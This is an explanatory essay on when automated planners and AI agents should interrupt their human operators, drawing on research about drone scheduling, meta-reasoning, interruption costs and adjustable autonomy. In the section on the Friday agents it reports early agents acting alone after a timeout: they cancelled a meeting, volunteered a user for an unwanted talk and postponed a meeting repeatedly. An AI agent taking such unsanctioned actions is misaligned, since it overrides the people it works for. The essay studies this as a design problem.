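# When an automated planner interrupts its human operator: effects on performance and trust

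## What does it mean for a planner to decide when to interrupt a person?

An automated planner is software that works out a sequence of actions, or a schedule, to reach a goal. It may be a program that routes a group of drones or an AI agent that writes code or compares suppliers. Many planners have an operator, a person who supervises them and can accept, reject or change their plans. The operator often has information that the software lacks, but has limited attention. So besides working out what to do next, the planner has to decide whether interrupting the operator at a given moment is worthwhile.

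*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2011) describes a simulated mission in which one person supervises four unmanned vehicles: a rotary-wing drone, a fixed-wing drone, a boat and an armed drone. The vehicles search an area for moving targets, track the ones they find, and destroy those the operator has confirmed as hostile. Meanwhile, the planner keeps recomputing the schedule. When a new schedule is predicted to perform 10% better than the current one, a button on the operator's screen turns green and flashes. Pressing it opens a display that shows the two schedules side by side. The operator can accept the new one, alter it by dragging tasks in, or go back to the old one.

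The planner can typically produce a plan that is better, at least in theory, about every ten seconds, which would mean about sixty comparisons in a ten-minute mission. (In their experiment, the researchers limited the prompts to one every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.) The operator also has to classify each new target, answer chat messages from a command center, send vehicles to neglected parts of the map and approve missile launches. It seems unlikely that anyone could do all that and also evaluate sixty schedules carefully.

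### Fast, brittle, and in need of a person

The planner is fast partly because the vehicles share the work. Each vehicle bids on tasks, and its bid for a task is how much that task would raise its own plan's score. Each task goes to the highest bidder, and the bidding repeats until no assignments conflict. For four vehicles and ten tasks, this takes less than a second, while a person might need minutes or hours.

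The planner's weak point is also the score it maximizes, which it calculates with a formula called an objective function. Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) point out in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that this formula typically covers only the variables its designers chose in advance, with fixed weights. Engineers call such software brittle because it does well in the conditions its designers foresaw but can do badly in others. The four-vehicle planner keeps a probability map of where undiscovered targets may be, but it can't represent uncertainty about a vehicle's health or about whether a task will go as scheduled. It also looks only four waypoints ahead when it plots a search path, because the computation grows exponentially with the path's length. A distant corner can therefore go unsearched until the operator sends a vehicle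 there.

This means that the 10% behind the flashing button is measured by the planner's own score, and the operator may judge plans by different criteria. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues in which operators scheduled drones with the help of an algorithm. The instructions stressed target value and mission time, yet the best plans by those two criteria came from an interface that did not let people change the objective function. Participants later explained that they had set their own limits on risk and weighed other things too. With six participants, the result is only suggestive. Whether the participants chose well depends on whose objective one takes as correct, and the planner's formula cannot determine that.

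Operators mostly contribute knowledge that is missing from the objective function. In the four-vehicle experiment, cooperative operators working with the planner found up to 50% more targets than an operator who approved whatever the planner proposed, though that figure is based on the nine of the 31 participants who worked with the planner as instructed. Operators made no measurable difference to tracking, which depends on quick and exact calculation. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) observe that people need to collaborate with automation because it is brittle, but that doing so can give them a high workload.

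Some decisions wait for the operator's approval, while others go ahead unless the operator steps in. Engineers often say a person is "in the loop" when approval is necessary, and "on the loop" when the person supervises and can intervene. The four-vehicle system mixes the two arrangements. The operator must approve every missile launch, and every new plan before the vehicles receive it. But the vehicles schedule their own refueling, and they may swap tasks among themselves if this does not affect the plan's overall quality. The arrangement determines what happens when the operator fails to respond. If the operator ignores the green button, the vehicles carry on with the old plan and miss whatever the new one would have gained. If a planner acts by default and the operator overlooks a warning, the mistaken action goes ahead.

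Many machines need human help but do not plan for it. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) discusses the Mars rover Curiosity, which enters a "safe mode" when it detects certain irregularities and waits for engineers on Earth to construct a new plan. Zilberstein distinguishes such machines from systems whose planning includes what people can do and how uncertain their response is. A robot vacuum cleaner that texted its owner to ask to be carried to the next floor would be a simple example of the second kind. To weigh whether to interrupt someone, a planner needs at least a crude model of that person.

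### The value of computation

The theory behind that weighing began with programs that worked without a person to consult. A chess program can always examine more moves before it plays, but at some point the extra search is no longer worth the time. *Meta-reasoning* is reasoning about reasoning, which here means deciding whether further thought, or a person's input, is worth the time and effort. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace it to the 1960s, when the decision analyst Matheson applied Howard's theory of the value of information to computation and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed controlling chess search in the same way.

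Two decades later Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, tried the idea on the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions, although both used the same formula to judge a position. The quantity at the center of their approach is the *value of computation*. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) summarizes it, this is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the computing. For a program that could spend a further time *t* before acting:

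value of computing for *t* = (expected utility of the best decision after *t*) − (expected utility of the best decision now) − (cost of spending *t*)

When no further computation has a positive value, the program should stop and act.

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, apply this reasoning to a medical emergency. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in respiratory failure or only in mild distress, and a program must recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. A patient in failure runs a high risk of cardiac arrest without a ventilator, but a patient put on one unnecessarily may take a long time to come off it and risks pneumonia in the meantime. These risks determine the probability of failure above which the program should recommend the ventilator. The program can improve its estimate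 of that probability by computing for longer, but if the patient is in failure, every delay makes treatment less useful. More computing helps only if it might move the estimate across the threshold, because otherwise it delays treatment without changing the recommendation.

In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) use a small calculation to show that the right amount of computing depends strongly on urgency. Suppose a complete answer is worth 1, and after *t* seconds the program has an answer worth 1 − e^(−0.1*t*), so early seconds improve it more than later ones. If each second of delay reduces the value by 0.04, the program should stop after 9.16 seconds, when the gain from computing a little longer equals the loss from delay. The net value is then 0.23. If the loss per second doubles, the program should stop after 2.23 seconds, for a net value of 0.02.

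Working out whether more thinking is worthwhile also takes time. Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, show that doing this perfectly leads to an infinite regress, because the planner must also decide how long to spend deciding how long to think. Practical systems cut the regress short, commonly by considering only whether one more step of computing would be worthwhile. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever this shortcut favors more computing, the best possible policy does too. However, the shortcut tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes several computations.

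Newer methods learn the trade-off from experience. In *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) train a controller that chooses when, where and how to plan. Their example is a robot in a radioactive building, where pausing to plan is riskier in some places than in others. The robot plans where radiation is low so that it can cross the dangerous stretches without stopping.

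### From computing to asking

Instead of computing for another second, a planner can ask its operator a question, which may improve the decision but takes the operator's attention. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, weighed this trade-off for email notifications. They treated human attention as "the most valuable and scarcest commodity in human-computer interaction", and their rule was roughly to send an alert when the benefit of knowing sooner outweighs the distraction.

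Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, extend the reasoning to several AI agents that share one person. In their opening example, one coding agent is building a sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. Another is writing a checkout page and needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. In the model that follows, an agent can search existing records for its answer, which takes time and may fail, or it can put the question to the person. The model charges separately for notifying the person, for the time the person spends on the answer, and for each period in which the task remains unfinished. Search and question become two ways to buy the same piece of information. (The model also takes every human answer to be correct, which is generous.)

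A person is an unusual source of information. How much an interruption disrupts the operator depends on what they are doing when it arrives, much as the harm from the robot's planning time depends on the radiation around it. But the robot can measure radiation, while a planner can usually only guess at the operator's attention. The operator may also answer late, or not at all. A program can estimate what further search would yield from how its past searches went. To estimate what the operator would add, it has to value knowledge it lacks, using the same model whose gaps made the operator useful, so a planner with no variable for engine trouble will never compute a reason to ask about it.

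Research on this problem goes by several names. In *mixed-initiative planning*, a person and a program build a plan together, as in the MAPGEN system for planning Mars rover activities. *Adjustable autonomy* concerns how much control an agent keeps and when it gets help from a person or hands over control. *Interruption management* deals with whether and when to interrupt someone. Zilberstein describes two measures used in robotics. "Bother cost" is how often, or for how long, a robot asks for help, and "neglect time" is how long a person can ignore a request before performance drops below some threshold.

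### Kinds of interruption and their outcomes

The green button is a *replan prompt*, a signal that the planner has a new plan for the operator to compare with the current one. An *alarm* is a warning that the planner predicts a problem or has low confidence in its own action. The four-vehicle planner might raise one if a target seemed likely to escape before any vehicle could return to it. A *confirmation request* is a pause in which the planner asks the operator to check or approve its work. For example, the armed drone follows its target until the operator orders the missile launch. The agent's questions in Wang and colleagues' model are similar to confirmation requests, but they are meant to get a missing fact rather than a yes or no.

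An alert can be right or wrong, and so can the absence of one. For an alarm about an escaping target, the possibilities are these:

| | The target is about to escape | The target is not about to escape |
|---|---|---|
| **The planner alerts** | Hit: the operator has a chance to act | False alarm: the operator loses time and attention for nothing |
| **The planner stays silent** | Miss: the target escapes unless the operator happens to notice | Correct silence: the operator carries on undisturbed |

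*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) uses a very similar grid for LookOut, a program that scanned a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. The user either wanted the help or did not, and the program either acted or held back. LookOut could only estimate the probability that the user wanted help, so it had to act above some threshold and hold back below it, though it could also ask the user when it was unsure. Lowering a planner's threshold for alerting its operator makes it miss less trouble but raise more false alarms. Only a better estimate of how likely trouble is can reduce both errors.

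Replan prompts are harder to place in the grid. A proposal that the operator rejects looks like a false alarm, but comparing schedules may have led the operator to a better one. The cooperative operators in the four-vehicle experiment disagreed with about 30% of the planner's proposals and made slightly modified plans.

How an operator responds to alerts also depends on what the operator has come to expect of them. *Compliance* is taking the action an alert calls for, and *reliance* is assuming that all is well when there is no alert. An operator can show one without the other, for example by opening the schedule comparison at every flash but still scanning the map between flashes for problems that the planner has not flagged.

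*Workload* is the demand that the work places on the operator. One measure of it is *utilization*, the share of a session in which the operator is busy with tasks. Cummings and colleagues count time spent on replanning, chat messages, search tasks, target identification and launch approvals, but not on monitoring. An operator who is watching four vehicles intently but has nothing to click therefore counts as idle.

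*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the planner is in the situation at hand. An operator who trusts the planner too much may accept its output without enough checking. Clare and colleagues link this tendency, known as automation bias, to complacency, fading skills and a weaker grasp of what is going on. An operator who trusts the planner too little ignores good plans or redoes its work by hand. A planner can be more reliable in some parts of a job than in others. In the four-vehicle mission, a well-calibrated operator would let the planner track known targets but question its choice of where to search next.

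## What does an interruption cost the person who is interrupted?

Suppose the operator of the four vehicles is partway through classifying a target when the green button starts flashing as an alert. The target stays on the screen for a moment, so the operator can finish classifying it, or at least note where to pick up again, before pressing the button. The operator then does the interrupting task, which is to compare two schedules, and returns to the target. Researchers call the time between the alert and the start of the interrupting task the *interruption lag*. The *resumption lag* is the time between the end of the interrupting task and the first action on the interrupted one.

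Lost time is the easiest effect to measure. But the operator may also return to the wrong step, or return promptly and then make a worse decision about the target. Most experiments measure only one or two of these effects, so they can miss harm that another measure would show.

### How a suspended goal fades

Many of the experiments on resumption test an account of memory by Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*. A goal, in their sense, is a mental record of something a person intends to do, such as checking whether a boat is hostile. Earlier theories often treated goals as a stack, in which finishing the top one automatically brings back the one below. Altmann and Trafton argued that goals are ordinary memories and that people forget them in the ordinary way. Whichever goal is most active at a given moment directs what the person does. Leaving aside reminders and random fluctuation,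 a goal's activation is:

activation = ln(*n* / √*T*)

Here *n* is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind, and *T* is the goal's age in seconds. A goal called to mind ten times in its first second has an activation of 2.3. If the person then stops thinking about it, activation falls to 1.15 when the goal is ten seconds old and 0.26 when it is a minute old, so more than half of the drop happens in the first ten seconds.

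The interrupting task brings its own goals, which are newer and therefore usually more active in memory than the goal of the interrupted task. To recover that earlier goal, the person needs a cue that brings it to mind. The cue works only if the person had both the cue and the goal in mind together before leaving the task. A half-completed form can be such a cue if it is still on the screen after the interruption.

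Altmann and Trafton tested their model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs and often has to set one move aside to make another. They had no interruption data of their own, but their model predicts that people take longer to resume a task after a longer interruption, with each extra second of interruption adding less delay. A warning before the interruption should help if the person uses it to link the goal to a cue.

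Most of the evidence favors warning people before an interruption. People who get eight seconds' notice prepare more and resume faster than people who get none, although those who get none improve with practice. However, *If Not Now, When?* (Adamczyk and Bailey, 2004) cites an experiment by Miller in which training people to rehearse before the switch made them perform worse on a complex task.

### Length and difficulty

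Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, tested the prediction about length. Students programmed a simulated video recorder by clicking buttons to enter a show's start time, end time, day and channel. Every few seconds the screen switched to another task, in which they followed a jittery airplane symbol with the mouse, then switched back. In the first experiment, twelve students had interruptions of 3, 8 or 13 seconds. Their first click after an interruption took 1.55 seconds on average, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks when they weren't interrupted. Each interruption therefore added about 0.6 seconds, besides its own length.

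A second experiment extended the interruptions to 58 seconds. On the curve that Monk and colleagues fitted to the results, the resumption lag is about 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.52 after 13 seconds and 1.80 after 58. It began to level off somewhere between 13 and 23 seconds. This may explain why Gillie and Broadbent, in experiments from 1989, concluded that length alone was not critical. Their interruptions lasted 30 seconds and 2.75 minutes, by which point most of the fading would already have happened. (The curve rests on six averages from eleven students, so I would not lean on its exact shape.)

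In the third experiment, 36 students each faced one of three kinds of interruption. Those who saw only a blank screen resumed in 1.32 seconds, and those who followed the airplane took 1.61. A third group heard a series of letters and had to say whether each came before or after the previous one in the alphabet, which gave them little chance to think about the video recorder. They took 1.79 seconds and made more errors when they returned. The time they took to resume also grew faster with the length of the interruption, by 39 milliseconds for each extra second compared with 11 for the blank screen. Hodgetts and Jones (2006), using the Tower of London puzzle, also found that people took longer to retrieve a goal after longer interruptions and after more complex ones.

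These delays are short. At 0.6 seconds each, sixty schedule comparisons in a ten-minute mission would add 36 seconds of resumption lag, probably much less than the comparisons themselves would take. But the students could resume easily because the software put the cursor back where they had left it and a card beside the monitor listed the settings they had to enter. An operator returning to four moving vehicles has more to reconstruct, and a first click doesn't show that the operator has finished doing so.

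### Between tasks or in the middle of one

The timing of an interruption may matter more than its length. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave fifty people short computer tasks such as adding four-digit numbers, counting words in a table and answering questions about a passage. From time to time a window covered the work, and they had to choose a headline for a news story or decide what to do with some shares. All participants had the same work to do, but the window appeared about halfway through a task for half of them and just after they had finished a task for the other half.

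The people interrupted midway through tasks took 3% to 27% longer on them than on the tasks they did without interruption, not counting the time spent in the window. The average time for addition rose from 31.5 to 39.1 seconds, while the time for filling in a registration form hardly changed. The people who got the window between tasks did not slow down. However, the two groups' overall completion times did not differ reliably, which Bailey and Konstan attribute to large differences in individual speed.

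The midway group also made about two errors per ten tasks, compared with one for the other group. They made more errors even on uninterrupted tasks. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people who expected an interruption were holding some attention in reserve for it. If so, a planner that sends unpredictable prompts could impair the operator's performance even when it isn't sending any. Anxiety rose in both groups over the session, by 11.7 points for the midway group and 6.3 for the other, on a scale from 20 to 80.

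To find good moments to interrupt a task, Adamczyk and Bailey first had 25 people watch recordings of computer work and mark where one step ended and the next began. They used these marks to predict good and bad moments, then had an experimenter interrupt 16 other people with news stories at those moments as they edited documents, summarized video clips and searched for publications. In the editing task, a good moment was just after correcting a mistake and a bad one was during the correction. Participants rated interruptions at bad moments 56% more annoying, and the software 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at good ones.

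Timing had no detectable effect on task time or resumption lag. However, Adamczyk and Bailey logged events only to the nearest second, so they could have missed differences as small as those Monk and colleagues measured, which were fractions of a second. Some of the annoyance may have had little to do with mental workload. In the video task, the bad moment came while the clip was playing, so the news story blocked the participant's view of it.

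Bailey and Konstan report that Zijlstra and colleagues (1999) found that people editing documents worked faster when interrupted, enough to make up for the time spent resuming, but became more anxious. The participants set their own pace, so they could speed up. Those who were interrupted also had more work in total, which could explain their anxiety. That doesn't explain Bailey and Konstan's own result, because their two groups had the same amount of work.

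### Losing one's place

Some errors come from losing track of a sequence. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) had 300 students repeat a cycle of seven small judgments in the order of the letters in UNRAVEL. At U, for example, they decided whether a character was underlined or in italics, and at R whether it was red or yellow. About every six steps, they had to stop and type a short string of characters. Each judgment had its own pair of response keys, so the researchers could tell whether a student had answered the right question incorrectly or had answered a different question.

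When the interrupting typing task took 4.4 seconds on average, students chose the wrong step 5.8% of the time immediately afterward, against 1.8% on later steps. When it took 2.8 seconds, about as long as a single step of the main task, the figures were 4.3% and 2.0%. The judgments themselves were no less accurate than usual. After the shorter interruptions, students chose the wrong step about twice as often but were not measurably slower, so measuring resumption lag would not have revealed the problem. When students made errors after an interruption, they tended to repeat the step they had just completed, whereas at other times they were more likely to skip one.

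Repeating or skipping a step can have serious consequences. Monk and colleagues note that US accident investigators attributed several plane crashes partly to interruptions of preflight checklists. Training may not protect against this kind of error. In the World Economic Forum's *Stop interupting experts at work, the results could be fatal* (2017), Altmann describes a nurse who is interrupted while preparing a dose and must then remember whether the patient has had it. He expects a more experienced nurse to remember less accurately, because skilled people work faster, and it is harder to recall which action came last when the actions are closer together in time.

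A good display can reduce the problem. Altmann and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments found the opposite pattern, in which people resumed the task more slowly but made no more errors. They suggest that many of those tasks had richer displays that let people work out where they had been if they took the time. A planner's interface that marks the last completed step would let the operator avoid a likely error by taking a moment to check.

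### Worse decisions, and sometimes better ones

There is less evidence on decision quality, and it is more mixed. Speier, Valacich and Vessey (1999), whose results Monk and colleagues summarize, found that interruptions improved decisions on simple tasks and impaired them on complex ones. A person doing easy work has attention to spare, and an interruption may improve their decisions by making them more alert or focused. A person working on a complex problem is holding a lot of information in mind, and an interruption can make them forget some of it.

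Another experiment, *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process*, tracked how people gathered information before making a choice. Interruption did not make their choices worse overall and showed no sign of changing how they searched. The results are consistent with people remembering part of what they had seen before the interruption and combining it with what they learned afterward. So forgetting some information does not necessarily lead to a worse decision, at least when the remaining information supports the same choice.

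Interruptions may also help people doing monotonous work. Altmann and colleagues cite Ariga and Lleras (2011), who argued that attention to a long, repetitive task fades because people get used to it, and that a break lets them return to it with fresh attention. An interruption could therefore help an operator who has been watching a quiet map for an hour. Powers (2019), in *Examining the Effects of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies*, considers the timing of an interruption an important reason why some experiments find harm and others find benefits.

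Comparing two schedules for four vehicles looks much more like a complex decision than a simple one. If Speier and colleagues' result carries over, the middle of that comparison is a bad time to interrupt the operator again, even if the resumption lag would be short. A short lag could be a bad sign, because an operator who decides immediately may not have rebuilt the understanding that the decision depends on.

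### Waiting for an agent

People who work with AI agents face a newer version of the problem, since they hand over a task, wait a minute or two and then have to check the result. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve people who used agents daily. The participants could rarely predict how long a wait would last. Ten often watched the agent for mistakes, which could feel like wasted time, and eleven switched to other work. One had caught an agent looking in the wrong folder, but most found the running record of an agent's reasoning hard to follow.

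The researchers then built Sidecar, a side chat that reads the agent's work as it happens. It lists decisions the agent has made without instructions and suggests ideas to explore, but it cannot change the work. Sixteen people used agents to make short videos or small web applications, once with Sidecar and once without. Across 119 waits, with a median length of just over a minute, participants spent 35% of the waiting time on other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. With Sidecar, their median rating of how fragmented their attention felt fell from 6 to 3 on a seven-point scale, but their rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5.

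Some of that demand came from thinking harder about the task, which participants welcomed, and some from working out what Sidecar's suggestions meant, especially when they concerned work several steps ahead or arrived in quick succession. Six participants noticed decisions they did not want while the agent was still running and they could still step in. Pu and colleagues relied on logs, ratings and interviews, which do not establish whether the finished work was better. Five participants also mentioned novelty as a reason for their engagement.

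Waiting for an agent does not fit neatly into the sequence of alert, switch and return, because the agent's work, unlike a half-finished sum, changes while the person is away. The agent may also finish, stall or need an answer at any moment, so people keep part of their attention on it while they do something else. One participant described the result as "your vigilance is everywhere." Resumption lag would not capture this divided attention, because it begins before the agent interrupts them.

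### From the laboratory to the operator

Operators are more like the people waiting for agents than the students programming a video recorder. Vehicles keep moving while the operator looks at a schedule, so the operator has to catch up on events as well as remember a goal. Bailey and Konstan cite an experiment by McFarlane in which interrupting a task that needed continuous attention harmed performance on both that task and the interrupting one. They also cite Latorella's finding that pilots made more errors with interruptions that used sound, or that switched between sight and sound, than with other kinds. Interruptions can therefore cause errors in trained people too, but there is little reason to expect the same delays or error rates.

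A larger difference is that most of the laboratory interruptions, such as a news headline shown during an addition task, were unrelated to the main task. A replan prompt concerns the same vehicles and targets that the operator is already thinking about, which could make it easier or harder to return to the suspended task. The schedule display might remind the operator of that task. But similar material can also be easier to confuse, and Gillie and Broadbent suggested that an interruption's similarity to the main task is part of what makes it disruptive. An operator who has just compared two routes for the same boat might misremember which one is in effect.

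Resuming the task at the same point is also not always right. If the operator accepts a new plan, the target they were classifying may now be assigned to a different vehicle or matter less. An experimenter who measured only how quickly operators resumed would count a pause to reconsider as a harm of the interruption, even though the new plan may require that pause.

Waiting for a task boundary is also less practical in a live mission. A warning about an escaping target may be useless by the time the operator finishes another task, whereas Bailey and Konstan's participants lost nothing when a headline arrived a few seconds later. In the laboratory, the interrupting task only took time away from the real work. For an operator, comparing schedules is part of the work, so the time it takes has to be weighed against any improvement to the plan.

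## How can a planner calculate whether an interruption is worth it?

To weigh the time an operator spends on a review against the improvement it may bring, a planner has to measure both in the same unit. Seconds are a convenient unit to start with, but some losses, such as a missile fired at the wrong boat, cannot be measured in seconds.

### The rule for a single decision

Suppose a planner is about to carry out a plan and could first ask the operator to review it. Let *p* be the probability that the plan is wrong and *q* the probability that the operator would catch the error. Let *L* be the loss avoided by catching the error, and *c* the loss caused by interrupting.

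If the planner goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, it incurs *c* for certain, and an error still slips through with probability *p*(1 − *q*), so the expected loss is *c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. Asking is therefore better when:

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a wrong plan would waste 600 seconds, a review takes 20 seconds, and the operator catches 80% of errors. The planner should interrupt when *p*, the probability that the plan is wrong, is above 20 / (0.8 × 600), or about 4.2%. If the operator catches only half of the errors, the threshold rises to about 6.7%.

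So the planner should interrupt an inattentive operator less often, even though that operator is also less likely to spot trouble unaided, because a review that misses half the errors is less useful but still takes 20 seconds. If reviews get worse with repetition, frequent interruptions will also raise the threshold. Instead of reducing interruptions, a designer could try to raise *q*, for example by marking the part of the plan where the planner's confidence is lowest.

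The rule also omits the harm done when an operator rejects a good plan. Suppose that in 2% of reviews of a correct plan, the operator swaps it for one that wastes 600 seconds. This adds at most 12 seconds to the expected time lost by asking and raises the threshold from 4.2% to 6.5%.

This reasoning is standard decision theory. For the email program LookOut, Horvitz calculated the threshold from the utilities of the four possible outcomes. The program should act when the probability that the user wants help is above this value:

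threshold = harm of a needless action / (harm of a needless action + benefit of a wanted one)

In the example, a needless review costs *c*, and reviewing a wrong plan gains *qL* − *c* on average. Horvitz's formula then gives *c* / (*qL*), the same threshold as before.

LookOut could also ask users whether they wanted help, which creates two thresholds instead of one. Suppose that acting is worth 1 if the user wants help and 0 if not, while holding back is worth 0.2 if the user wants help and 1 if not. If the program could not ask, it should act when the probability that the user wants help is above 56%. If asking is worth 0.8 either way, the program should hold back below 25%, ask between 25% and 80%, and act above 80%. Asking is most useful in the middle of the range, where it is least certain whether the user wants help.

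Users of LookOut could set the thresholds directly without specifying utilities, but any threshold implies a judgment about how bad an error is compared with an interruption. For example, an operator might choose to review every plan with at least a 10% chance of being wrong. If each review takes 20 seconds and catches 80% of errors, that threshold implies that an uncaught error loses the operator 250 seconds. If the loss is actually 600 seconds, the threshold is too high.

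### Where the numbers come from

Horvitz and colleagues proposed allowing for uncertainty about what a person is doing by averaging the cost *c* of an alert over the person's possible states of attention, weighted by the probability of each. Their software estimated these probabilities from the person's calendar, the time of day, sounds in the office, and mouse and keyboard activity.

One way to get the costs is to ask people. *Coordinates* (2013) describes a system whose users put a dollar value on being interrupted in different kinds of meeting and at different times of day. Again using invented amounts, if there is a 75% chance that someone is in a meeting where an interruption costs $20, and the cost is otherwise $4, the expected cost is $16. However, people may price interruptions badly. The students who lost their place in the UNRAVEL task after short interruptions were not measurably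 slower, so they may not have noticed much harm.

Measuring an interruption only in seconds of review time also leaves out some of its drawbacks. *LHAW* (2026), which concerns AI agents that carry out dozens or hundreds of steps, lists three drawbacks of asking a person for clarification: the interruption itself, the delay before the person answers, and the loss of trust when an agent asks too much. It leaves for future work how to combine these with the value of the answer.

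The loss *L* is easy to overstate, because the operator might notice the problem without an alert. Horvitz and colleagues therefore compared an email alert with what would happen if the person checked the inbox at the usual time. The alert's value is the rate at which delay causes losses, multiplied by how much sooner the person reads the message. Similarly, if an operator looks over the whole map every 40 seconds, an alarm reveals an escaping target only about 20 seconds sooner on average. The alarm would help more if the operator were absorbed in chat messages, but the interruption would probably also be more disruptive.

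Grouping alerts can also change whether an interruption is worth it. Suppose two alerts would each save 15 seconds, and an interruption takes 20 seconds for one alert or 25 for both together. Neither alert is worth sending alone, but sending both together saves a net 5 seconds. Horvitz and colleagues caution that adding up the values this way overstates the benefit when the alerts concern the same thing.

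That leaves *p*, which is usually the planner's estimate of its own chance of error. Near the threshold, a mistake in this estimate loses little time. In the original example, a planner that puts *p* at 3% when it is really 6% does not interrupt, and loses about 9 seconds on average. One that makes the opposite mistake wastes about 6 seconds on a review. The serious mistakes involve problems the planner cannot represent, such as engine trouble, because it in effect sets their *p* at zero.

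### When the operator may not answer

The discussion so far has assumed that the operator answers as soon as the planner asks. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software that the researchers' own group relied on, whose users were not guaranteed to answer immediately. Each member had an agent called Friday that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. Friday's hardest regular decision was whether to tell the others that its user would be late.

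An early version of Friday learned from examples when to decide for itself and when to ask its user. After asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday would act on its own. One agent reached the limit and wrongly canceled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

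Scerri and colleagues concluded that the agent should plan the whole sequence of handovers in advance. They call this sequence a *transfer-of-control strategy* and write it as a string of letters. H means giving the decision to the human, A means giving it to the agent, and D means changing the arrangements to gain time, for instance by delaying the meeting. H(5)A means asking the person, waiting up to five minutes, and then letting the agent decide if there is no answer. The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decision would be, how likely the person is to answer at each moment, and how much is lost by waiting and by changing the arrangements.

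The agent can calculate the best time limit from these quantities. Suppose the person's decision is worth 100 points and the agent's 60, and the person takes five minutes to answer on average, with the same chance of answering in every minute. Another minute of waiting then has an expected benefit of about 40 / 5 = 8 points. Suppose also that waiting loses points at a steadily rising rate, which is 2 points per minute after one minute, 4 after two, and so on. The agent should wait up to four minutes, when the rate of loss reaches 8 points per minute, and then decide for itself if the person hasn't answered.

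If the agent's own decision is worth only 10 points, the benefit of waiting is 18 points a minute and the limit becomes nine minutes. If the person instead takes an hour to answer, the limit for the original decision falls to about 20 seconds, so asking is hardly worthwhile. The response times come from Scerri and colleagues, who used averages of five minutes for someone at a workstation and an hour for someone with a handheld device. The other numbers are invented, but the example shows why a fixed limit of five minutes worked badly.

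Sometimes an agent should wait for an answer without a time limit. If each minute of waiting does the same harm and the person is always equally likely to answer, an agent that was right to ask has as much reason to wait after an hour as it had at the start, so it should keep waiting. Making the decision itself becomes worthwhile when the harm per minute grows or an answer becomes less likely.

Scerri and colleagues calculated the value of several strategies with rough figures for their own meetings, assuming waiting costs that rose exponentially:

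| Situation | Agent decides (A) | Ask and wait (H) | Ask, then agent decides (HA) | Ask, delay meeting, then agent decides (HDA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | about −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | far lower still | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses come from the exponential penalty and shouldn't be taken literally; their ranking matters more. Asking helps a lot when the user is nearby, but not at all when the user is away and a large meeting is waiting. Delaying the meeting is barely worthwhile in the first row and not worthwhile in the others.

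The version of Friday that planned this way ran continuously for about seven months in 2000, with ten main users, and monitored nearly 700 meetings. It never repeated the serious mistakes of the earlier version, though it sometimes asked a few minutes sooner than necessary. This was not a controlled comparison, and the developers were among the users. Some people also began arriving a minute or two early so that their agent wouldn't decide they were late and delay the meeting.

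One of their simulations complicates the one-decision rule, in which a greater loss always favors asking. As the researchers raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, Friday at first asked in more situations and then in fewer. Friday could safely decide alone when the penalty was low. When it was very high, the risk of a slow reply was too great, so Friday decided alone even though its decisions were poor. Higher stakes may therefore make a planner less likely to ask if they also raise the penalty for delay.

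It would be unacceptable for a planner to make some decisions alone. Friday's users could forbid it from acting alone in situations they specified, and the planner then looked for the best strategy within those limits. The launch approval in the four-vehicle mission is one such limit.

### Looking beyond the present question

A planner loses less time waiting for an answer if it has other work to do. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a purchasing agent needs the longest delivery time its manager will accept, which may be in the records of earlier orders. If the agent has finished everything else, it should search the records before interrupting the manager. If it still has to calculate the suppliers' costs, it should ask at once and do the calculation while it waits, because a search would delay that work.

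In their numerical example, the probability that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when there is one more piece of work to do, even though the agent behaves optimally in both cases. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses a person's time.

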